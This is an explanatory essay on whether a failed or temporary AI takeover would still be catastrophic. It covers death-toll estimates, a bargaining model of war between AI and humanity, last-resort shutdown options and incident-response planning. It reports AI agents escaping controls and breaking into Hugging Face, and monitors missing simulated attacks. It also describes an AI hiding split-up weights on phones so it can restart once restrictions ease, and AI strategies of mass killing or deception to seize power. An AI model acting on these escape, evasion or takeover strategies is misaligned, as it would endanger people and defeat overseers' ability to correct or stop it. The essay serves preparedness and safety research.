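# Whether a Temporary or Failed AI Takeover Would Still Be Catastrophic

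## What counts as temporary, failed and catastrophic

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems seize enough power that humans can no longer direct or remove them. People worry about this largely because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable AI may have reason to acquire them even if its developers never intended it to. The concern is greatest for a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its developers and the public want. Much of the writing on the subject assumes that an AI able to seize control of the world could also keep it, so humanity's loss would be permanent.

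The usual arguments may be wrong to assume that an AI takeover would succeed and last. Humans could stop the attempt, fight over it for years, or overthrow the AI after it had won. If an AI could not keep power for good, the danger might seem much smaller than those arguments imply. Several authors make parts of this case, mostly while arguing about something else.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classed a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as extremely horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. His later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), estimated how many future lives such a recovery would save. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 human lives lie ahead, more than a million times the number of people alive today. The same paper quotes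 the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the step from 99% to 100% is much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because only the death of everyone ends human history. By the same reasoning, even an extraordinarily cruel AI takeover would be far less bad than a permanent one if it eventually ended and the survivors rebuilt.

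A second consideration is that an AI too weak to hold power may also be too weak to do the worst things with it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely strong AI power, and the case for expecting such power is speculative. Bales does not argue that a short takeover would do less harm than a long one, so his paper only partly supports this point.

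Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, report an argument by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin that disempowering humanity has expected downsides as well as benefits for an AI, and that we should not expect an AI to try it where the downsides are larger. A short stay in power would presumably reduce the benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior AI would find the task easy, so the downsides would be small. This reply applies less well to an AI that has good reason to expect removal than to one that can expect to win and stay in power.

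### Four ways a bid for control can end

An AI's tenure is how long it holds power after seizing it. The outcomes below differ in how much control the AI gains and whether it ever loses it.

| Outcome | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | Humans stop the bid before the AI gains general control | An AI copies itself to rented servers and attacks a power grid; operators shut the servers down within a week |
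| Contested takeover | The AI holds some territory, infrastructure or institutions while others fight it | An AI runs the data centres and drone factories of one region while several armies besiege it |
| Temporary takeover | The AI gains general control and later loses it | An AI governs the world for twelve years, until a human resistance cuts off its power supply |
| Permanent takeover | The AI gains general control and never loses it | An AI rules for as long as there is anyone to rule |

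One event can pass through several of these categories. Bales gives reason to expect contested takeovers, since humans would probably retaliate against force and use whatever AI systems they still controlled. If several AI systems were competing, humans might also ally with some against others. A temporary takeover could also end without an overthrow, if the AI lost interest in controlling humans. Bales describes a middle range of capability in which an AI is strong enough to overpower people but could still benefit from their labour or be threatened by their resistance. An AI that grew beyond that range might leave humans alone, particularly if its own goals were modest.

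Humans could also lose power permanently without AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a future in which AI spreads through society without any sudden jump in capability, and human influence declines until it can't be recovered. This scenario falls outside the definition of takeover because no one seizes power, but it shows that seizing power and keeping it are separate matters.

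People living through a takeover could not be sure whether it would last. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a global totalitarian takeover, made possible by AI, that looks almost certain to be permanent. An observer shortly afterwards would still have to allow some chance that the dictatorship would be short-lived.

### Two yardsticks for catastrophe

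Whether a temporary takeover would be catastrophic depends on what "catastrophic" means. It can refer to present harm, meaning the death and suffering of people alive during the event, or to long-term loss, meaning how much of humanity's future the event destroys.

Present harm on a world scale is usually called a global catastrophe. A common threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people today. Governments use a far lower threshold for a serious emergency. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, take theirs from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. It classes a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reach $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion adjusted for inflation. They then searched 130 works for descriptions of AI escaping human control and found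 40 scenarios that qualified, only 12 of which had enough detail for a cost estimate. The estimates ranged from about $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction. Even the lowest estimate was some twenty times the national threshold. A failed attempt could therefore be a national disaster without coming close to killing a tenth of humanity.

The standard term for long-term loss is existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 paper defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The 2013 version specifies that the extinction must be premature and the lost potential must be for desirable development. The essay *are existential risks just about humanity* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition of existential catastrophe from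 *The Precipice*, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bostrom's definition states that the loss of potential must be permanent, and Ord's implies it, because potential that people can still recover has not been destroyed.

A temporary takeover can therefore be catastrophic in present harm without being an existential catastrophe. Suppose an AI kills a billion people, rules for ten years and falls, and the survivors restore a free and prosperous civilisation within a few generations. This would be the worst event in recorded history in present harm, but it would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same distinction. It counts human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as existential endpoints, and states that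 for the last of these "a finite interruption of control is insufficient".

They calculate the chance of an existential outcome by way of a catastrophe as the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that humanity then reaches one of the three endpoints. With invented figures of 10% for a catastrophic takeover and 90% for avoiding all three endpoints afterwards, the existential risk by this route is 1%. Better prospects of recovery would lower that figure, but the risk of the catastrophe itself would still be 10%.

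An existential catastrophe could also involve little present harm in the ordinary sense. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could remain numerous, healthy and prosperous while permanently losing any say over civilisation's direction.

The damage from a temporary AI takeover may be permanent. If the AI falls but industrial civilisation never returns, the outcome is existential under Bostrom's definition, however brief the takeover was. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom calls this unrecovered collapse and adds that anyone predicting it should explain why recovery would not occur.

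Definitions also differ on when to judge whether an event is an existential catastrophe. Greaves considers defining one as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under this definition, a takeover that proves short-lived and does no other lasting damage does not qualify. Greaves also considers definitions based on expected value, which weight each possible future by its probability at the time. If everyone had good reason to think a takeover was permanent, the expected value of the future would fall sharply when it happened, and the takeover would seem to count as an existential catastrophe even if the AI later lost power.

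Bostrom's figures also rest on the moral assumption that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists. Greaves notes that some theories of population ethics, especially those that tie value to effects on particular people, give a less clear verdict on extinction. Readers who hold such a view have less reason to judge a catastrophe mainly by its long-term losses. They also have much less reason to be reassured that a takeover would be temporary, because the strongest reason for reassurance is the size of the future it would leave intact.

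### Regaining control at extreme cost

Policy documents use the term "loss of control" more often than "takeover". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, applies the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Permanent takeovers fall under "impossible", and failed, contested and temporary ones fall under "extremely costly", although an attempt that engineers shut down easily within hours would not meet the definition. Experts disagree about how likely these scenarios are and whether outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible.

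The previous edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues observed that this left open whether an event counted as a loss of control if recovery was very difficult but possible. The new wording makes explicit that an event can count even if people eventually regain control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase.

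*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Ross Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds a planning framework on this distinction. Where recovery is possible but would take enormous resources, governments need plans to contain the AI, neutralise it and rebuild. Where recovery is impossible, no response plan will help, and the only useful work is to harden power grids, weapons and other systems beforehand so that recovery becomes possible, even if it would still take enormous resources. On this view, whether a takeover is temporary or permanent depends partly on preparation.

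Stix and colleagues also classify loss of control by whether people can contain it. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage but can be contained, perhaps at great cost, while "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in extinction. They treat severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harmful process) as separate dimensions, but they found no independent data on persistence and used the same economic estimate for both. Every scenario on their graph is therefore exactly as persistent as it is severe. Their method cannot represent a severe but short-lived event, such as a takeover that killed hundreds of millions of people and ended within a year.

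### The five parts of the harm

Persistence in this sense also leaves out repair. Stix and colleagues compare it to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones up again. A full account of a temporary takeover needs both, along with the harm that people do in fighting back. It can be set out as a sum:

Total harm = D + C + (h × T) + U + A

- **D, deaths in the seizure.** These are the people who die while the AI is trying to take control, whether or not it succeeds.
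- **C, the cost of stopping it.** Gruetzemacher separates this from the harm of the incident itself. The most drastic measures in his framework shut down power and production, and accept catastrophic collateral damage in order to prevent an existential outcome.
- **h × T, harm under AI rule.** Here h is the harm done in an average year of the AI's rule and T is its tenure in years.
- **U, damage never repaired.** This covers losses that continue after the AI has gone, such as an industrial base that nobody rebuilds.
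- **A, arrangements that survive the AI.** A human faction might inherit its surveillance network, for example, and keep using it.

The last two can reach the scale of long-term loss, but need not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a technology that lets a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources. That loss would be too small to count as the drastic curtailment that Bostrom's definition requires.

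Only h × T grows directly with tenure. Suppose, for illustration, that the seizure kills 100 million people, stopping the AI kills another 50 million, and each year of its rule kills 5 million. Leaving U and A aside, a ten-year rule brings the total to 200 million deaths. Cutting the rule to one year shortens it by nine-tenths but lowers the total by less than a quarter, to 155 million. Both totals look small next to a thousand-year rule, which would add 5 billion deaths at the same rate. The reassurance rests on that comparison, and it is much weaker as a claim about how bad a short takeover would be.

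The other terms may still depend indirectly on tenure. Removing an AI could do more damage if it has had years to entrench itself, and a long rule gives people more time to lose the skills they would need to rebuild. The yearly rate h may also change, since a ruler that expects to fall soon has less reason to preserve what it governs.

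## How many people a bid for control could kill

Unlike the harm under AI rule, the number of people killed during the seizure of control depends on how the AI tries to win, which depends largely on how strong it is compared with everyone who might resist.

### Why the killing may come first

An AI far stronger than all of humanity could disarm its opponents and leave most people unharmed. A weaker one might resort to mass killing to improve its odds. It could kill or disable the people best placed to stop it. It could threaten mass harm to deter governments from shutting it down, and carry out the threat if they tried anyway. It could also cut off electricity, communications and food supplies to prevent an organised response. Most of the victims would then be people who took no part in the fighting and died for lack of clean water, medicine or food.

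*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also argues that a less powerful AI is likely to kill a larger share of people, because it would otherwise struggle to secure a high chance of success. The essay estimates that a successful takeover by misaligned AI would, on average, kill about half of the people now alive, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

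Only some of these deaths require the AI to stay in power. The largest cause in the estimate is industrial expansion, in which an AI economy grows until it ruins people's environment. It kills an expected 30% of people and accounts for 15 of the 25 percentage points of extinction risk. Expansion on that scale needs continued control, so an early overthrow could prevent much of it. The takeover itself is a separate cause, and the essay's guess is that it kills about 25% of people on average in cases where expansion does not wipe out humanity. Overthrowing the AI later would not prevent those deaths, which would number roughly 2 billion at today's population.

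These numbers are Redwood Research's rough guesses on a very speculative topic, and they assume that the AI wins. The essay gives no figure for failed attempts, but it says they could also kill many people, particularly if there are many rogue AIs, because the chance that at least one would gain from mass deaths is then higher.

Humans might do much of the killing themselves. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two AI systems announce that they are humanity's new government. More than a few per cent of people, but fewer than half, accept them. A world war between the two camps kills a large portion of humanity before the AI systems' supporters win. The AI systems keep the survivors comfortable for a time, then exterminate them once the economy no longer needs human workers. If a resistance had overthrown the AI systems after the war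 but before the extermination, the takeover would have been temporary, but the war would have killed just as many people.

### What it would take to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the American research organisation RAND, published in May 2025, examines whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer explains the method in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they excluded lesser catastrophes such as the collapse of society.

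The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter (global cooling caused by soot from burning cities blocking sunlight) would most likely leave survivors. People are too numerous and widely spread, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

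Pathogens came closer to being able to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* quotes them as saying they "cannot rule out the possibility".

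They were firmer about geoengineering, which they called a true extinction threat. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable for people. They were less sure what AI would contribute to such a plot.

Vermeer's team judged that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept running without human support. They thought it plausible that someone could build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

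The study's implications about harm short of extinction are more relevant to a temporary takeover. Several of the obstacles to extinction only come into play after an enormous number of people have died. The hypothetical disease that leaves 800,000 survivors does not cause extinction, but it kills more than 8 billion people. An AI that wanted power would not need to hunt down remote communities. It could also cause mass death without aiming to, because a war over who controls the world's infrastructure could kill hundreds of millions of people as a side effect.

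The need for human support does not guarantee restraint either. According to the RAND passages in The Sociable, a pandemic that killed enough people would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure on which AI currently depends. This makes extinction harder to achieve, but it would not save the people who died before the shutdown. A reckless or mistaken AI could kill most of humanity and then lose control because too few people were left to maintain its data centres. That would be a failed or very short takeover with a death toll in the billions.

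Critics replied that the study had tested the wrong thing. A superhuman AI would have no reason to confine itself to three methods that human analysts had thought of. More importantly, conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want, because they only need to break the ability and will to resist. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. On this argument, an AI could gain control with similarly few deaths and then cause extinction by any method it liked, with no deadline.

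The last step of that reply fails if the AI loses power, because the AI then has a deadline, even if it doesn't know it. The Dutch example also suggests that a seizure of power could kill far fewer people than the figures above, but it is not a very comforting precedent. The Dutch army was already losing when the country gave in to the invaders' threat to bomb more cities, and such a threat works only if the other side believes it. The occupation lasted only five years, yet the occupiers and their collaborators sent roughly 100,000 Dutch Jews to their deaths.

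Some people doubt that a bid for control could kill billions of people without killing nearly everyone. They argue that humans faced with mass killing would fight back as hard as they could, and would either stop the AI early, with few deaths, or lose the armies, hospitals and power grids that had been keeping the death toll down. After that, little would prevent the AI from killing nearly everyone. This argument is reasonable if the AI can do without people, but less convincing if it depends on the same power grids, because the collapse it caused would cripple it too.

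### Nuclear war, famine and pandemics

Past wars give some sense of scale. *Environmental Health* estimates that the First World War killed around 10 million people and the Second over 50 million, with more than 140 million war-related deaths in all between 1500 and 1990. The common threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, which today would be more than five times that total.

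A nuclear war could kill more than a tenth of humanity, mainly through famine. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of human extinction, reports estimates by Xia and colleagues from 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people and one between the United States and Russia over 5 billion. Explosions would cause a small part of these deaths. In the larger war, they would kill about 360 million people, and soot in the upper atmosphere would then block sunlight for years, cutting the calories from the world's main crops by around 90% within three or four years. The model assumes that countries stop exporting food. By contrast, Xia and colleagues estimate that a war with 100 small weapons would kill 27 million people directly and leave about 255 million without food, together well below a tenth of humanity.

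The larger numbers depend on how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises. The same review cites Reisner and colleagues, who expect less soot and milder effects. A more recent assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not settle the matter. Its committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. It found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the detonations to the fires, the climate, the harvests and the human response. The committee also thought a country was more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Its largest baseline scenario has 2,000 warheads, against 4,400 in the US–Russia war that Xia and colleagues modelled. But its remit excluded radioactive fallout, which would add to the deaths. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) shows that scientists were still divided after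 the committee reported.

None of these studies is about AI. They are relevant to a takeover because an AI might deceive leaders into using nuclear weapons, or because governments might have given it a role in deciding whether to use them. RAND researchers considered both routes. An AI could also start a nuclear war by accident, if one government mistook the AI's actions for an attack by another government.

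Pandemics have an even wider range of possible death tolls. Historians often put the toll of the 1918 influenza at about 50 million, though estimates vary widely. That was nearly 3% of the world's population, a share that today would be over 200 million people. An engineered disease could be much worse, but forecasters do not expect it to kill everyone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a group of forecasts to calculate the chance that a pandemic caused by a genetically engineered pathogen would lead to human extinction if one occurred. The chance is 0.2% based on forecasts by superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and 3.9% based on those by experts in the field.

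The forecasts define extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, so a pandemic that left 10,000 people alive would count among the 96% or more that are not extinction events. Low odds of extinction are therefore compatible with very large death tolls. The forecasts also concern engineered pandemics in general and do not estimate what an AI would do if it wanted to weaken humanity before a bid for power.

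### Why a war with AI might not stay limited

These are estimates of what violence could do, but an AI and humanity might never fight, just as most conflicts of interest between states never become wars. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines this question by applying the bargaining model of war, a standard tool from political science, to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have almost no need to bargain. A takeover is also most likely to fail or be reversed when the two sides have comparable power.

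In the model, an AI and humans dispute a stock of resources. Suppose the AI has a chance *w* of winning a war, and the war destroys a share *s* of the resources. Fighting is then worth *w*(1 − *s*) to the AI and (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*) to humans. With an even chance of victory and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each side can expect 40% of the original stock from war. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%. Because war always destroys something, such a deal always exists if the two sides agree on the odds and can trust each other to keep to it.

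Humans and the AI may disagree about the odds of winning. If each side gives itself a 60% chance, each will insist on 48%, and a deal is still possible. If each gives itself 80%, each will insist on 64%, and no split can satisfy both. Goldstein expects large disagreements because scores on AI tests do not translate into chances of military victory, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and both sides would have reason to bluff. He also thinks many people will assume that AI can only ever be a docile tool, and so treat victory as certain. In this example, humans who were certain of winning would insist on 80%. Even if the AI gave itself only a 30% chance, it would want 24%, and the two demands would add up to more than 100%.

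Trust is even harder if the AI is growing stronger. Suppose humans have a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 30% chance from next year on. Suppose also that war destroys 20% of all resources and the winner keeps the rest from then on. Over eleven years, fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 11, or about 6.2 years' worth of the whole stock, to humans. If they keep the peace, the most the AI can give them in the first year is everything. In each of the following ten years, the AI could expect 56% from fighting (0.7 × 0.8), so it will leave humans at most 44%, which brings their total to at most 5.4. Humans do better by attacking at once, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. The AI could solve the problem with a promise to leave humans a larger share later if they could rely on it, but nothing would force the AI to keep it.

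Goldstein points out that some of the most obvious compromises would shift power between humans and AI. An AI would become weaker if it accepted an off-switch and stronger if humans let it improve itself. A sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than steady growth, which gives the two sides time to adjust their bargains.

The part of his argument most relevant to the death toll is about what happens once fighting starts. States often limit their wars without a formal agreement, for example by stopping at a coastline or a border, avoiding nuclear weapons, or sparing each other's cities. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious stopping places focal points. They usually work because both sides have something similar to lose, so an army that spares enemy civilians can hope that the enemy will spare its own side's civilians.

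An AI may have no civilians, no cities and no territory. Biological weapons would not infect it, and it might see no special reason to treat nuclear weapons differently from conventional ones. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Both get 0.4 if they both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should expect to gain from holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too. Without focal points, neither side has much reason to believe this, so they could end up in a total war that both would have preferred to avoid.

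Goldstein does not estimate how likely such a war is or how many it would kill. He also assumes that the AI weighs costs and benefits and can negotiate, which may be wrong. An AI that could not or would not bargain would make a deal impossible. To create the missing symmetry, he suggests that humans could grant AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster they would destroy in retaliation. He also suggests reducing the reasons to fight by measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, or giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they gain from trade.

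### When a bloodless takeover is more likely

A capable AI might still prefer to avoid killing people. Until machines can run power stations, mines and chip factories without people, an AI would need human workers to survive. Violence would also alert governments that might otherwise notice nothing until it was too late. Redwood Research adds that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies during a transition. An AI could instead gain influence gradually by making itself indispensable to companies and officials, and meet little resistance because few people would recognise what was happening.

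A very powerful AI might also spare people because it would lose very little by doing so. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and require it to give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain. Even a slight concern for human survival could make that worthwhile.

But sparing people requires this little sacrifice only once the AI is secure. Suppose an AI could raise its chance of winning from 60% to 70% by killing a large number of people. By holding back, it would give up, in expectation, a tenth of what it would gain by winning, which is about a hundred million times more than a billionth. Redwood Research accepts that very slight concern for people would do little to reduce deaths while the AI is seizing control. To reduce those deaths substantially, human survival would have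 to be one of the AI's main priorities.

An AI's need for workers is better protection, but only for the people it needs. It gives the AI a strong reason to avoid indiscriminate methods such as a pandemic, because the technicians in a data centre rely on farmers, drivers and manufacturers in many countries. The AI has much less reason to avoid attacking a rival power whose industry it can do without. The protection also weakens as robots take over more of the work.

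A bloodless seizure is most plausible when the AI has a commanding lead, or when it still needs people and has time to gain power unnoticed. Mass killing becomes more likely when the AI and humans are closely matched, when the AI expects humans to shut it down soon, or when it is competing with other AI systems and cannot safely wait. An AI with good reason to doubt that it could hold power will often be in one of these more dangerous situations, because the weakness that makes its rule insecure also makes victory uncertain. But an AI might win power entirely by deception and lose it years later when people discovered what had happened, in which case few or no people would have died in the seizure.

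Even if the AI preferred to avoid violence, many people could still die, because humans might choose to fight it. Some of the data centres it runs on may be in cities, and Goldstein observes that there may be no obvious way to attack these without killing large numbers of civilians.

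## The damage done by stopping a rogue AI

People could end an AI's rule quickly by shutting down the power grids and networks it runs on, but people also need those systems. The resulting deaths and losses could exceed the harm the AI did while in power.

Stopping a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside human control, does the least damage before the AI has spread. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their controls during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards changed its procedures so that an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

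A pause like this does very little damage, but someone has to notice the problem first. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. According to Axios, the monitoring never caught half of the attacks and caught only eight of them every time. Once an AI has copied itself to machines in many places, shutting down any one of them won't stop it.

### Three last resorts

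*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the US government's survival. It covers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take quickly and alone. It assesses three: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools that attack the rogue AI.

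A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small electronic components. A slower part of the pulse could do catastrophic damage to power lines and connected equipment.

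The electromagnetic pulse from one warhead could reach more than a million square kilometres, but it would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000, an area the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spaced out, with gaps of unknown length between them, to let the atmosphere recover.

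The AI's computers might survive an electromagnetic pulse. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold, and the large data centres, the main targets, may have good shielding. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. Power grids are probably more vulnerable, and a blackout might stop the AI even if its computers still worked. But if the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the attack might harm humans more than the AI, because they would have lost the electricity, computers and communications they needed to fight it.

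Other governments would also see American nuclear weapons exploding over their territory. Without convincing advance warning, this would look like the start of a nuclear war, and they might retaliate. The famine after a full nuclear war could kill billions of people, far more than most failed takeover attempts would probably kill. Vermeer concludes that HEMP may not be viable, and that if people know which machines the AI is using, cutting the power to those data centres or their region would be better.

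*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped AI's electricity quickly enough. Officials would first have to find the hardware, and backup generators might then keep it running. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running when the grid connection failed. The study considers a moderately dangerous AI on identifiable machines. In a worse emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, but by then the AI could have spread to machines that only a much wider shutdown would reach.

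An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt one:

- **Withdraw the routes.** Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network providers withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes of its own.
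- **Disable the directory.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail within about a day of a shutdown. An AI could avoid the problem by using the numerical addresses directly.
- **Disconnect the hardware.** There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private cables and satellites would still carry some.

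All three ways of stopping a rogue AI could hurt people more than they hurt the AI. If the internet were shut down, hospitals, banks, factories and emergency services couldn't easily work around the loss, while an AI might be able to. Existing copies of the AI would also remain, and people would have to coordinate the search for them without the internet.

Specialised AI tools would probably do the least damage to everything else. One proposal is "digital vermin", self-copying programs that use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another is a hunter/killer AI that finds and deletes the rogue AI's copies. The hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices. But restrictions that kept the hunter under human control might also make it too weak to win, and without them people could lose control of a second AI. Digital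 vermin could keep clogging the world's computers after the rogue AI had gone if they had no off-switch, which Vermeer treats as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

The paper concludes that none of these options is reliable, although the AI tools look somewhat more promising than the others. Combining the options might work better but could still fail. The paper examines only what one country could do alone and at short notice, so it doesn't address how well several governments could do with a plan they had already agreed on.

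### Why a short incident could mean a long shutdown

If a shutdown works, people still have to decide when to end it. Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes according to how much infrastructure people would have to restrict or shut down.

| Class | Response to a hostile AI | Likely cost of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of defensive AI | At most, disruption at a single data centre |
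| 1 | Shutdown of networks, computing clusters and robots | Economic damage and severe supply-chain disruption |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production | Loss of medical care, food and water supplies, probably affecting billions of people |

In every class, the response has two stages. Containment cuts off what the AI depends on, such as data centres, networks or electricity, so that it cannot spread or act freely. Neutralisation then removes the AI or makes it permanently harmless. If people restored the infrastructure before finishing neutralisation, any surviving copies could start again, and the danger would be almost as great as before.

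Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that, before the shutdown, splits up its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hides the pieces on many people's phones and computers. It also leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When governments appear to be relaxing their restrictions, the program reassembles the weights and restarts the AI. The AI would probably run slowly, but it would have learned from its first attempt.

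It could be very hard to prove that no such copies existed. A surviving AI would have good reason to stay quiet, and people living without networks would be desperate to turn them back on. One sure method is to keep some restrictions in place indefinitely. People might be able to restore electricity, for example, but leave the networks disconnected. The only other sure method is to replace all computers and networks, which Gruetzemacher doubts any society would do unless the damage was already close to existential.

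The harm from stopping an AI can therefore keep growing long after its rule has ended. Suppose an AI holds power for two weeks, and the shutdown needed to remove it kills 2 million people a month through shortages of food, clean water and medicine until engineers have cleared out every copy. The shutdown would kill 2 million people if that took a month, and 72 million if it took three years. The real death rate would change as stocks ran out and people adapted. Governments might also keep emergency powers that they took during the shutdown.

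Nobody has good estimates of how many people would die as a result of stopping a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher argues that even a few days without digital infrastructure could cause enormous supply shocks, and that no close historical precedent exists because earlier economies were less fragile. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, cites a 2018 warning from an American advisory council that a major grid failure could disrupt water, communications, transport, banking, fuel and healthcare. These systems depend on one another, so losing several at once could be much worse than losing them one at a time.

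Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities should use a given class of response only when the harm from the AI is roughly as large as the harm the response would cause, so responding at that threshold would roughly double the total harm. The rule works poorly if officials count only the harm already done, because an AI might do little visible damage until it was ready to take over. Gruetzemacher also describes Class 2 measures as suitable when humanity is about to lose control, which would allow officials to act earlier. However, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that the industry's safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if the AI gains control of enough resources before anyone detects it.

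### Choosing a response without knowing the attacker

Officials might have to make these decisions before they know that an AI is responsible. RAND explored this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published that October, reports the results. The 50 players took the roles of senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and most of the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

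The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that no one controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide, were taking over factories, and did not communicate with anyone.

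In the first part, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that might include China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would quickly need China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while working closely with it.

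A wrong guess could therefore add a war between nuclear powers to the damage the AI does. Waiting for better evidence could be dangerous too, because the AI would have more time to spread. The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, including preventive measures that were themselves disruptive.

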